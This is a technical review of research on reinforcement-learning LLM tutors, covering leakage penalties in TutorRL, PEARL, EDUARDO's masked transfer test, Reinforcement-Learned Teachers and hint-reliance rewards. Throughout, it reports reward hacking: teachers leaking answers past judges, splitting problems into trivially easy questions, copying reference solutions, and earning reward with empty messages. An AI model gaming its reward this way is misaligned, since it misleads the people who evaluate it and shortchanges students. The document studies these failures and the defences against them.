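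A large penalty also weakens the signal about which honest lessons work best. Take a group of four dialogues about one problem. Two are honest lessons, with solve rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and two are leaks, each with a solve rate of 1. If the judges reject only the leaks, GRPO assigns these advantages:

| λ | Better lesson | Weaker lesson | Each leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
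| 1.5 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 0.5, training favours the better lesson but doesn't discourage the leaks. With a penalty of 1.5, it discourages the leaks but reinforces the weaker lesson almost as much as the better one.

If every dialogue in a group leaks the answer and the judges reject them all, the ordinary penalty has no effect because it lowers every reward by the same amount. Training then reinforces whichever leak helped the student most. The hard variant avoids this by giving all the dialogues the same reward, but the teacher then learns nothing from that group.

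### What happened as the penalty rose

The gain below is the rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points. A separate model, Gemma3-27B, judged leakage in the test dialogues.

| Training | Gain | Dialogues with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
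| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard variant, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| No reward for student success | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.5 cut leakage by 64.4 points and gain by 5.3 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cut leakage by another 19.7 points and gain by another 9.7 points, so the loss of gain per point of leakage avoided was about six times as large as in the first step.

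Raising λ did not always reduce leakage, which rose from 10.6% to 18.4% when λ went from 0.75 to 1.0. The teacher trained at 1.25 also did better than the one at 1.0 on both measures. The 7.8-point rise is too large to put down to chance among the 500 test dialogues. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, since the researchers report only one result for each setting. The general trend is therefore more reliable than the choice of any particular λ.

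The run without the success term rewarded the teacher only for satisfying the judges. That teacher leaked the least, but the student gained less than with the untrained teacher. Rewarding student success therefore does more than encourage leaks. At λ = 1.5 the student gained 21.2 points. Even if every detected leak had raised the student's solve rate on that problem from 0% to 100%, leaks would account for only 5.4 of those points. The rest must come from dialogues that the judge passed.

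The teacher trained with the hard variant leaked answers about as often as the one trained with the ordinary reward at λ = 1.5, but its student gained 8.6 points less, possibly because the teacher learns nothing from groups of rejected dialogues. When the hard variant's teacher could reason in private before replying, the student's gain rose to 20.5 points and leakage rose to 6.9%.

A more capable teacher can do better without this training. DeepSeek V3 raised the student's solve rate by 39.3 points while leaking the answer in 46.6% of dialogues. The 7B teacher trained with λ = 0, which could give away only the answers it knew, produced a smaller gain and leaked about twice as often.

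All these leakage rates depend on what the judge counts as a leak. Macina and colleagues tested the same untrained Qwen model with their own rules and judge and found leaks in 93% of its dialogues, whereas Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had found them in 29.3%. TutorRL-7B leaked in 83%, so training still reduced leakage on the stricter measure, but only by 10 points.

One of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' examples shows how a leak can look like guidance. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of its squaring key and gets 9. The original number was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The teacher trained at λ = 0.75 asks the student for 9², then says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The student replies "81". The researchers present this as a good example of guiding a student without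 giving the answer, although the teacher stated an answer and it was wrong.

Their leakage prompt may be partly responsible. It instructs the judge to look for a teacher that reveals too much too early, such as by giving the full answer in its first message. A teacher that asks a couple of questions before stating the answer is harder to reject under that rule. Increasing λ would raise the penalty for a rejection, but it would not help the judge detect this kind of leak.

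### Scoring leakage alongside other qualities

*PEARL* leaves the solve rate out of the reward. Its judge model reads the whole dialogue and scores the teacher on eight criteria: accuracy, control of leakage, completeness, cognitive load (whether the teacher presents a manageable amount of information), Socratic guidance, metacognition (whether the student reflects on its own reasoning), adaptation to the student and emotional support.

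This weakens the incentive to leak but does not remove it. If the judge considers the lesson incomplete, the teacher gets no reward on any criterion. A dialogue that leaks the answer but completes the lesson can therefore score higher than one that doesn't leak it but stops too soon.

An external judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the teacher's control of leakage at 76.5 out of 100 after training, up from 41.1 for the base model. Higher scores mean less leakage. *PEARL*'s own judge, which is more lenient, gave the base model 63.8 and the trained model 89.3. The same judge already gave the model 75.9 before reinforcement learning began, when it had only learned to imitate tutoring dialogues written by DeepSeek-V3.2.

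The first version of reinforcement learning raised the metacognition score from 57.9 to 90.8, but leakage control fell slightly, from 75.9 to 74.1. The researchers attribute this kind of imbalance to averaging the criteria into one reward, which lets those with the most variation dominate training. When they instead calculated a separate advantage for each criterion and averaged the advantages, leakage control rose to 84.7. This works rather like a penalty weight that adjusts itself to each group of dialogues, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a criterion with small differences as much influence as one with large differences.

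In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred GPT-5.1's dialogues to *PEARL*'s by 52% to 38%, even though *PEARL* leaked less and Gemini scored GPT-5.1 at only 51.6 for leakage control. The teachers did prefer *PEARL* to its own base model, by 64% to 31%.

### Earning the reward with easier questions

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, reward a teacher for the student's next reply instead of its final solution. Another model reads the dialogue and predicts the probability that the student will answer the teacher's latest question correctly. GPT-4o also scores the teacher's message for good teaching, and the researchers combine the two:

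score = λ × predicted success + (1 − λ) × teaching score

Here a higher λ gives more weight to the student's success, the reverse of its role in TutorRL. For each turn, the researchers collected possible messages from human tutors, GPT-4o and two Llama models. They paired messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the higher-scoring message in each pair.

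With λ at 0.5, the predicted success rate reached 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. The trained model's teaching score, 9.37 out of 10, was almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. The model also passed 99% of the checks for withholding the final answer.

The researchers found that the trained model raised the predicted chance of a correct student reply mainly by asking easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has to find the profit on 50 dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The trained model asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct reply was 59% for GPT-4o's message and 84% for the trained model's.

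This question may be good teaching, because it leaves several steps for the student, whereas GPT-4o had already done half the work. But the teacher chooses the question that determines its reward, so it can raise its score by dividing the problem into steps so small that the student never has to plan a solution. The check for withholding the final answer would not detect this. Changing λ would not have made GPT-4o's message win here either, because both messages received 10 out of 10 for teaching.

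Two university students compared messages from 50 turns and ranked the trained model's as more likely to get a correct reply than GPT-4o's or the human tutors'. However, their rankings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between their rankings and those of the model that predicted the student's replies was little higher, at 0.08. The evidence that the trained model's messages would help real students is therefore weak.

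### The limits of tuning

The penalty weight λ has to be tuned to the particular teacher and student. Leaks earn more reward as the teacher gets better at solving problems, and honest teaching earns more as the student gets better at using hints, so either change shifts the λ at which leaking stops earning more than honest teaching. Each of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training runs took about 48 hours on four GPUs and cost roughly $400, so trying six values of λ costs about $2,400 for one pair of models.

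Even with a well-chosen λ, the student is still tested on the same problem with the lesson in view, so a leak that the judges miss still gets the full reward. Macina and colleagues instead change the test so that stating the answer no longer raises the student's score, and they keep a fixed penalty for the leaks that remain.

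## Does testing the student on a new problem stop answer-giving?

Testing the student on a new problem helps, but not enough on its own. Macina and colleagues tested the student this way and hid the teacher's words during the test. Without a separate penalty, a teacher trained with this setup still gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues.

### Taking the explanation away

Researchers had the idea of removing the explanation before the test some years before they began training tutors this way. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained a student model to predict a teacher model's verdicts on film reviews. During training, the student saw each review, the teacher's verdict and an explanation, which marked the words that had supposedly mattered most. During the test it saw only new reviews. The value of the explanations was:

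accuracy after training with explanations − accuracy after training without them

Accuracy here means how often the student's verdict matches the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right.

Pruthi and colleagues withheld the explanations during the test because they can leak the verdict. To check whether this prevented leaked verdicts from raising scores, they made explanations that only encoded the verdict, marking the first tenth of the words if it was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A student that saw these marks during the test could get every verdict right without reading the review. When tested without them, a student trained on 1,000 coded examples matched the teacher on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without explanations and 93.9% for one trained with the best real explanations. One older type of student network improved with the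 coded marks, from 71.1% to 77.4%, but random marks raised it to 75.8%, so the leaked verdicts can explain little of the improvement.

A teacher could still pass the test by listing all its parameters as its "explanation", which would let the student copy it perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues prevented this by allowing only marked words as explanations. They also tried the test on 30 crowdworkers, who predicted the teacher's verdicts no better after seeing real explanations (68% and 69% for two methods) than after seeing random ones (75%). The differences were not statistically significant.

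In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) used this kind of test as a training objective. They adjusted the explanations so that students would better predict the teacher's outputs on examples without explanations. Saha and colleagues used a similar test with language models. The student's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6% when it first read examples with the teacher's explanations, and to 59% when it read examples without explanations. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the explanations.

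Pruthi and colleagues' student doesn't need the explanations at test time because training has changed its parameters. A frozen student can use the lesson only through its context, so researchers have to decide how much of the lesson to keep there during the test.

### A new problem and the student's own notes

Macina and colleagues keep the student's messages but mask the teacher's. Before the test, their method, EDUARDO, replaces each teacher message with the word "(hidden)", so the conversation keeps its back-and-forth format but only the student's half has any content. The student then attempts a near-transfer problem, a new problem that needs the same method as the one in the lesson.

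Gemini 3.1 Pro made the new problems by rewriting BigMath problems with different numbers or a different story. It then solved each one in a fresh context, and the researchers kept only those where this answer matched the one it gave when writing the problem. This catches careless errors but not mistakes the model makes both times. The student attempted each original and each new problem 16 times. The researchers rejected new problems that the student solved more than 75% of the time, or whose solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. In the 8,671 pairs that remained, the average solve rate was 29% for the originals and 28% for the new versions.

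One pair looks like this:

- **Lesson:** m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. Find m² − 2m + 1. (The answer is 8.)
- **Test:** r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. Find r² − 5r + 10. (The answer is 14.)

Both can be solved without finding the root. The equation already gives m² − 2m = 7, so the expression must be 8.

Not all of these rewards test the student on a new problem. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a chess tutor by rewarding it for how much a simulated student improves its move in the same position. Naming the best move would be an obvious way to raise that score.

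### One lesson, from start to reward

Before any lesson, the student solves the test problem above in 6 of 16 attempts. Suppose it starts the lesson by trying to calculate m and makes a mistake with the square root. The teacher asks what equation m has to satisfy, and the student writes m² − 2m − 7 = 0. The teacher asks whether it needs to know m. The student writes m² − 2m = 7 and gets 8.

For the test, the student sees its own lines from the dialogue and the new problem. Suppose it now succeeds in 11 of 16 attempts. Its solve rate has risen by 0.31 out of a possible 0.63, and dividing the first number by the second gives a gain of 0.50. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, then reads the dialogue three times for each of two gates, and the majority verdict counts. One gate requires the teacher's statements to be correct, and the other forbids giving away the solution. This lesson passes both, and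 its messages are short enough to avoid the length discount, so the teacher receives a reward of 0.50.

Here are some other ways the lesson could have gone, again with invented test results:

| Lesson | Correct attempts | Reward without gates | Reward with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student works out the steps | 11 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The teacher states "8" and the student repeats it | 6 of 16 | 0 | −0.20 |
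| The teacher writes the solution and the student copies it | 11 of 16 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| The teacher's questions are honest but confusing | 4 of 16 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Being told "8" doesn't help the student on a new problem, but if the student copies a full solution, the solution becomes part of its notes and the masking doesn't remove it. The test cannot distinguish copied lines from lines the student worked out itself, so only the gates distinguish the first lesson from the third.

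The correctness gate fails a teacher for making false statements, and also for dictating words for the student to repeat, leaving a student's mistake uncorrected or never engaging with the problem. The check for engagement matters because Macina and colleagues saw teachers send messages with no content and get rewarded for gains the student made by itself.

### Which condition does what?

Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher with the full method, then three more, each with one part removed. They evaluated all four on 494 held-out problems using the same masked test. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the teachers leaked answers. It had written the new problems but had not judged any dialogues during training. The last column shows how often a scoring model rated the trained teacher's next message above the human teacher's on MathDial, a set of dialogues between human teachers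 and a student played by a language model.

| Training | Gain on new problem | Dialogues with leaks | Preferred to human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Same problem in the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| No masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The gains are practically identical, although the teacher without gates leaked twice as often as the one with the full method. Macina and colleagues conclude that the student does about equally well whether it constructs the solution or copies it. Leaking therefore neither raises nor lowers the reward, so training does not remove it. This is also why a fixed penalty can work here without the tuning that TutorRL needed. The penalty only has to break a tie between leaking and not leaking, whereas in TutorRL it had to outweigh a large bonus for leaking.

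It is unclear whether training without gates preserved the teacher's habit of leaking answers or made it more common. The untrained 4B model leaked in 17% of dialogues, but 70% of its messages were blank because it used up its token limit on private reasoning. A blank message can't leak anything, so we don't know how often the model would have leaked if it had worked properly.

Testing the student on a new problem seemed to reduce leakage when the gates were in place, from 47% of dialogues to 31%. Some of the remaining leaks may be ones that Gemini recognizes but the training judge misses, since training does not penalize the teacher for leaks that pass the gate.

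The unmasked teacher has the lowest leak rate in the table, 13%, but 27% of its messages were blank and 40% of its dialogues hit the length limit. Even if all its leaks were in the dialogues that finished normally, the leak rate among those would be about 22%, still below the full method's 31%. So the cut-off dialogues alone don't explain the low rate, though the blank messages might. The experiment gives no good evidence that masking reduces leakage.

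Macina and colleagues trained each version once, at one model size. Resampling the test problems gives a range of 27% to 35% for the full method and 57% to 65% without the gates, so the choice of problems can't explain that difference. A second training run could still have produced different teachers.

### Larger teachers

The researchers used the same settings for four sizes of teacher. An asterisk marks untrained models that left more than 15% of their messages blank or had more than 15% of their dialogues cut short.

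| Teacher | Leaks before training | Leaks after | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17%* | 31% | 0.10* | 0.25 |
| 9B | 23%* | 25% | 0.22* | 0.25 |
| 14B | 98%* | 32% | 0.19* | 0.21 |
| 27B | 9% | 9% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Only the 14B teacher clearly learned to leak less. The 27B teacher leaked in 9% of dialogues both before and after training, compared with 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, neither of which had this training. But the 27B teacher's training did increase its student's gain without increasing leaks. In TutorRL, rewarding student success without penalizing leaks did not achieve this.

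Training may have made the 27B teacher's lessons slightly less accurate, despite the correctness gate. Gemini's rating of their factual quality fell from 4.77 out of 5 before training to 4.56 afterwards, while its rating for teaching rose from 4.20 to 4.50.

### Results on outside benchmarks

A teacher could learn to suit one frozen student and one judge without becoming a better teacher, so Macina and colleagues also tested with different students and judges.

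The MathDial comparison uses a scoring model from *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), trained to distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices'. The 27B teacher's message scored higher than the human tutor's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. The 4B and 9B teachers improved much more, from 30% to 78% and from 38% to 82%, though some of that gain may come from learning to finish a reply. The 14B teacher barely changed. On Eedi, a set of dialogues between human tutors and real students, the 27B teacher fell from 84% to 82%.

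Zhang, Ross and colleagues point out in *When Help is Unhelpful* that this scoring model's training biases it towards replies that guide the student over replies that give the answer away, whatever the situation. A high score is therefore good evidence that a teacher withholds the answer, but weaker evidence that withholding it was right at that moment.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, TutorMoments, to test that judgement. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked moments when the tutor should have given more support (scaffolding) or demanded more of the student (rigour). The model being tested takes over at one of these moments and writes three messages to a student played by another model. A judge model assesses whether the tutoring model did what the teachers recommended without helping too much. Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these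 moments with two prompts, a plain one and one that explains what the benchmark rewards.

| Model | Prompt | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoids too much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 27B | plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| EDUARDO 27B | plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Untrained 27B | explains the scoring | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO 27B | explains the scoring | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
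| Claude Opus 4.8 | explains the scoring | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Training made a large difference with the plain prompt. But the better prompt improved the untrained model's rigour by more than training did, and it raised Claude well above the trained teacher on two of the three measures. The advantage of training is that the behaviour no longer depends on the prompt. Training also made the teacher quicker, cutting its private reasoning with the plain prompt from about 970 tokens per message to 155.

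The absolute scores mean little because they depend on the student and judge. When Zhang and colleagues used a different student and judge, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.62, 0.21 and 0.46 with the plain prompt. They also caution against treating the human tutors in their data as a standard of good teaching, because the teachers who chose the moments were looking partly for missed opportunities.

### Why the student's gain is a poor way to rank teachers

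Before its training, the 14B model gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5%. Their students gained 0.19 and 0.21 respectively, so someone who saw only the gains would think the two models taught about equally well.

One reason is that the student improves without much teaching. The untrained 4B model left 70% of its messages blank, but its student still gained 0.10. The student had at least written something about a similar problem and could see it during the test. Another reason is that this student seems to reach a ceiling. Every reasonably capable teacher produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29, and many of the differences within that range are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

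Oddly, testing the student on the original problem, with the teacher's words masked, separates the untrained models better than testing it on a new one. The 14B model's student gained 0.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gained 0.41. When a teacher simply states the solution, the student writes little of its own to reread. However, the test doesn't separate the trained 4B teachers, whose students gained 0.37 to 0.40 regardless of how often the teachers leaked answers. These teachers had apparently learned to get useful lines into the student's notes whether or not the student had worked them out.

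Macina and colleagues therefore use the gain to train their teachers but compare the teachers on the outside benchmarks. This is reasonable because a noisy reward can still improve a teacher over thousands of dialogues.

### What the teacher learned to do, and stopped doing

Macina and colleagues also sorted the 27B teacher's actions on TutorMoments into 13 types. Explaining fell from 18.5% of its actions to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected with a gate against giving away the solution. Asking the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The reward has no term for justification, but a student that explains its reasoning leaves itself better notes. The training prompt may also have contributed, since it included the claim that students best remember ideas they have put in their own words.

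The largest category after training was guiding questions, which rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. This is harder to interpret as an improvement because Zhang and colleagues include in this category leading questions that funnel the student toward an answer one small step at a time, which can leave the student with very little to decide.

Meanwhile the teacher stopped assigning any independent work. Human tutors gradually withdraw their help so that the learner can manage later problems alone, but each training dialogue covers one problem and the test follows immediately. A teacher that steps back loses a chance to improve the student's notes, and its reward doesn't include the later problems where stepping back would have helped. The benchmark examines only three messages at a time, so it may miss some independent work, but the reward clearly favours continuing to help. A reward that covered several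 problems, with less help on each, might restore the behaviour, but Macina and colleagues haven't tried this.

### A frozen model is not a human learner

EDUARDO's masking is based on research showing that people remember what they work out better than what they read. The frozen student benefits equally from a line it copied and a line it derived, because both are in its context during the test. A person takes the exam from memory, perhaps weeks later, so copying probably helps them much less. Teaching and telling may therefore have performed equally well largely because the student was a frozen model.

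The student's mistakes may also be the wrong ones to practise on. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real middle-school students at the same points in their lessons. GPT-4.1, prompted with instructions adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, made the same kind of reply as the real student half the time. When the real student made an error, it made the same error only 2% of the time. Training smaller models on real dialogues raised the first figure to about 67% and the second to at most 8%. Macina and colleagues' student makes its own errors rather than imitating anyone's, but that is no reason to expect them to resemble a middle-school student's.

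Researchers can also give people a transfer test. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) used the first question of the next unit as the test. After AI-supported tutoring, 66.2% of students answered it correctly, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. Such tests are rare. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 88 studies measured human learning and only one measured transfer or delayed retention.

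EDUARDO's version of transfer is also narrow. Its test problems keep the structure of the originals, so a student can do well by putting new numbers into the original solution, without recognizing when the method applies, which is often the harder part. Macina and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a model can produce thousands of variants and a program can mark the answers. An equivalent test for an essay or an unfamiliar proof is not obvious.

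Some other fields do have families of related tasks. *Socratic Skill Learning* (2026) teaches skills to AI agents and tests them on unseen tasks from the same families. Teaching the agents after they had practised raised their average score from 72.3 to 74.8, but lowered it from 78.6 to 73.6 on one group of tasks. The study doesn't use these results to train a teacher. If it did, lessons that made the agents worse at related tasks would lose reward, even if they helped with the original task.

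## Can the student's own probabilities separate teaching from copying?

Testing the student on a new problem works only where researchers can supply a suitable one, but they can check the student's own probabilities without a second problem. In the algebra example, where x + 1/x = 5, the student sometimes tries squaring both sides without help, but it would almost never open with "The answer is 23". If the teacher's help leads to reasoning that is also fairly likely given the question alone, the student has some chance of producing that reasoning by itself. But the student has probably copied something if the reasoning is likely only when it can see the help.

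*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) calls reasoning "reachable" if the student could plausibly have written each step itself. Researchers can check for this by scoring the same reasoning with and without the help and comparing the results. Cetin and colleagues score the teacher's explanation this way, while Xia and colleagues score the solution that the student writes after reading a hint.

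### Reinforcement-Learned Teachers

Cetin and colleagues call their models, which write explanations with the reference solution in view, Reinforcement-Learned Teachers. Part of the reward is the student's log probability for that solution after reading the explanation:

understanding = average log P(solution token) + 0.01 × lowest log P(solution token)

The other part is a penalty for steps that make sense only to a reader who has seen the solution. At each token of the explanation, the teacher predicts the next token with the solution in view, while the student predicts it from the question and the explanation so far. The penalty uses the KL divergence between the two predictions:

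implausibility = average KL(teacher ‖ student) + 0.01 × largest KL(teacher ‖ student)

The full reward is:

reward = understanding − 3 × implausibility

Suppose an explanation of the algebra problem has reached a point where it must either square the equation or solve it for x. The teacher has seen the solution and would square with a probability of 0.9, but the student would do so with a probability of only 0.2. If we treat the choice as a single token, the divergence is:

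0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.15

Now suppose the teacher first points out that the question is about squares and that it never asks for x. If this raises the student's probability of squaring to 0.6, the divergence at that step falls to 0.23. The teacher therefore incurs a smaller penalty when it prepares the student for a step before taking it.

The terms with a weight of 0.01 matter more than that weight suggests. In an explanation of 2,000 tokens, a single step with a divergence of 5 adds only 0.0025 to the average, but it can add as much as 0.05 through the maximum. Without the maximum, a baffling step would barely count if the teacher surrounded it with easy ones.

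### Results with trained students

The student that scores the explanations is a frozen 7B model. Cetin and colleagues then train other students on the explanations and test them without any help. The scores below are a 7B student's averages over three mathematics and science benchmarks. Its average before this training was 39.2%.

| Source of the reasoning | 1,000 examples | 17,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
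| DeepSeek R1 (671B), cleaned up by another model | 42.4% | 46.6% |
| The 7B teacher, unedited | 47.4% | 49.5% |

More than half of the gap with 17,000 examples comes from graduate-level science questions, although the teacher trained only on mathematics and code. Sakana AI, the researchers' employer, announced the same result as 26.3% against 18.9%. Those figures match relative improvements over the untrained student, not accuracy scores.

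The 7B teacher had some help from the larger model, R1. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate examples of R1's reasoning, and the student that scored its explanations had trained on similar examples. The probability this student assigns to a piece of reasoning therefore depends partly on how closely it resembles R1's.

Another comparison used a 7B model trained in the ordinary way, with a reward for solving problems. A fresh copy of the same model was trained on its reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. That copy reached 38.6%, or 43.9% when GPT-4.1-mini had first tidied the reasoning, while a copy that started from the teacher's explanations reached 50.5%. This suggests that a model trained to solve problems doesn't automatically write good material for others to learn from, though the solver had no head start from R1's reasoning.

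The researchers also checked whether their reward predicts how useful an explanation is. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for every problem. They put the highest-scoring explanation for each problem in one dataset, the next highest in another, and so on, then trained a student on each dataset. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's results was above 0.89. This is good evidence for the reward, but the teacher had not yet learned to exploit it when it wrote those explanations. Explanations written after training are a better test because the teacher has by then had the opportunity to find shortcuts.

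### What the teacher does without the penalty

Cetin and colleagues trained one teacher without the implausibility penalty and another without the terms for the lowest probability and the largest divergence. They then trained a 7B student on each teacher's explanations.

| Teacher's reward | AIME | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Student before training) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.17 |
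| Full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.50 |
| No implausibility penalty | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.10 |
| No lowest and largest terms | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.43 |

Without the penalty, the teacher repeated the solution. For a problem asking how many sheets are needed to print N pages double-sided, its "explanation" was a copy of the reference write-up, including the headings and code. This made the solution very easy for the student to predict, because language models tend to repeat text they have just seen. But the copy didn't explain how to find the formula, and students who trained on such explanations did worse than if they had not trained at all.

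Dropping the lowest and largest terms caused a milder problem. The teacher's explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's, and in its answer to the printing problem, it checked the case N = 1 at least ten times. Such repetition adds easy tokens, which lower the average divergence, as the arithmetic above suggests.

A more tightly controlled experiment supports the idea that a writer who knows the answer needs a guard against leaking it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had an 8B Qwen model write solutions to 935 problems under two conditions. The model saw only the problem in the first condition, and in the second it also saw the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on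 each set.

The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as before training. The other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Every solution in both sets was correct, so checking the final answer could not have revealed the difference.

Much of the damage came from stating the answer early. Lee and colleagues trained a model on only the 438 solutions that mentioned the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, and it scored 64.2%. When they deleted just the line where each solution first stated the answer, about 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8%.

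Seeing the answer did little harm in itself. The student scored 90.7% when the model saw the answer but was told to derive the result first, and around 94% when the instructions were more neutral. This fits Cetin and colleagues' design, in which the teacher still sees the solution but loses reward for steps that depend on it. *DemoPSD* (2026) warns that a student trained to match the predictions of a teacher that sees the answer may memorize which answers go with which questions, because it can't get the teacher's extra information from the question.

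### Familiar reasoning can teach too little

Plausibility to the student is not all that matters in training data. If it were, the best data would be whatever the student already writes. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on reasoning from each of 11 teachers and looked for measures that would predict the results. The average surprise of the text, which is its negative log probability per token, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the student's later performance.

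A better predictor also took account of rank, meaning a token's place when the student's possible next tokens are in order of probability. Yang and colleagues divide the total rank of a text's tokens by their total surprise, and lower values are better. Here is the ratio for three single tokens, with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprise | Rank ÷ surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
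| The student's usual choice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| A less usual but natural choice | 0.1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| A choice out of nowhere | 0.001 | 60 | 6.91 | 8.7 |

The ratio favours steps that the student would rarely take but that still rank high among its options, like squaring both sides in the algebra problem. Its correlation with performance was 0.86. When the researchers used it to pick one of 33 solutions for each problem, the five students averaged 51.3%, compared with 45.1% with the least surprising solutions and 44.0% with random ones.

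So a penalty on implausible steps has to be balanced by a term that rewards new information, which in Cetin and colleagues' reward is the understanding term. An explanation made of familiar remarks would have a small penalty, but it wouldn't help the student predict the solution.

### How much did the student rely on the hint?

Xia and colleagues face the same problem with hints, because the student in their method, HiLL, must eventually work without them. Success with a hint can be a poor guide to how well the student will do without one. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained with full worked reasoning in its prompt scored 95.2% with such reasoning and 33.6% without it.

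When all eight of the student's attempts at a problem fail, the teacher writes four hints based on one of the failures. The student makes eight new attempts with each valid hint. The attempts made with the best hint then replace the failed ones in the student's training, and the teacher learns from how its four hints compare.

To judge whether the student could have managed without the hint, Xia and colleagues take each correct solution that it wrote with the hint and compute that solution's probability with and without the hint. They call the difference in log probability the hint reliance:

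ρ = log P(solution | question, hint) − log P(solution | question)

ρ is 4.6 if the hint makes a solution 100 times more probable, and 0 if the hint doesn't change the solution's probability. A hint's score is the average ρ over the correct solutions.

This average sets a limit on how bad the student can be without the hint. Let p be its success rate without the hint and p_h its success rate with it. Then:

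p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ)

The proof takes only a few lines. The probability of writing a particular correct solution is the probability of being correct at all, times the probability of that solution among the correct ones. This holds with and without the hint, so for each correct solution:

ρ(solution) = log(p_h / p) + log[P(solution | correct, hint) / P(solution | correct, no hint)]

Averaging over the correct solutions that the student writes with the hint turns the last term into the KL divergence between the student's distributions over correct solutions with and without the hint. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and rearranging gives the bound.

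Suppose the student succeeds in 3 of 8 attempts with a hint. If ρ is 1, its success rate without the hint must be at least 0.14. If ρ is 5, this minimum falls to 0.003.

The bound also implies that a hint that helps a lot on a very hard problem can't have a low total reliance. If the student solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 37.5% of the time with a hint, ρ must be at least log(37.5), or about 3.6, however good the hint is. The bound describes the student before it trains on these solutions. It gives a reason to expect that training on low-reliance solutions will help the student work alone, but only an experiment can confirm this.

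### From the bound to a reward

In training, Xia and colleagues divide each solution's reliance by its length in tokens, so that long solutions don't get a higher score just for being long. The teacher's reward for a valid hint is:

reward = [1 − pₕ⁸ − (1 − pₕ)⁸] × exp(−reliance per token / T)

An invalid hint gets −0.2. The bracketed term, or signal score, is the chance that a group of eight attempts has the mixed results that GRPO needs. The exponential is the transfer weight, which equals 1 when reliance is zero or negative. T, which the researchers set to 0.3, controls how quickly the weight falls as reliance rises.

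| Correct attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal score | 0 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0 |

The signal score already discourages the most obvious leak, because a hint scores zero if the teacher states the answer and the student copies it every time. But a leak that the student follows half the time scores nearly the maximum, so the teacher still has a reason to leak the answer vaguely.

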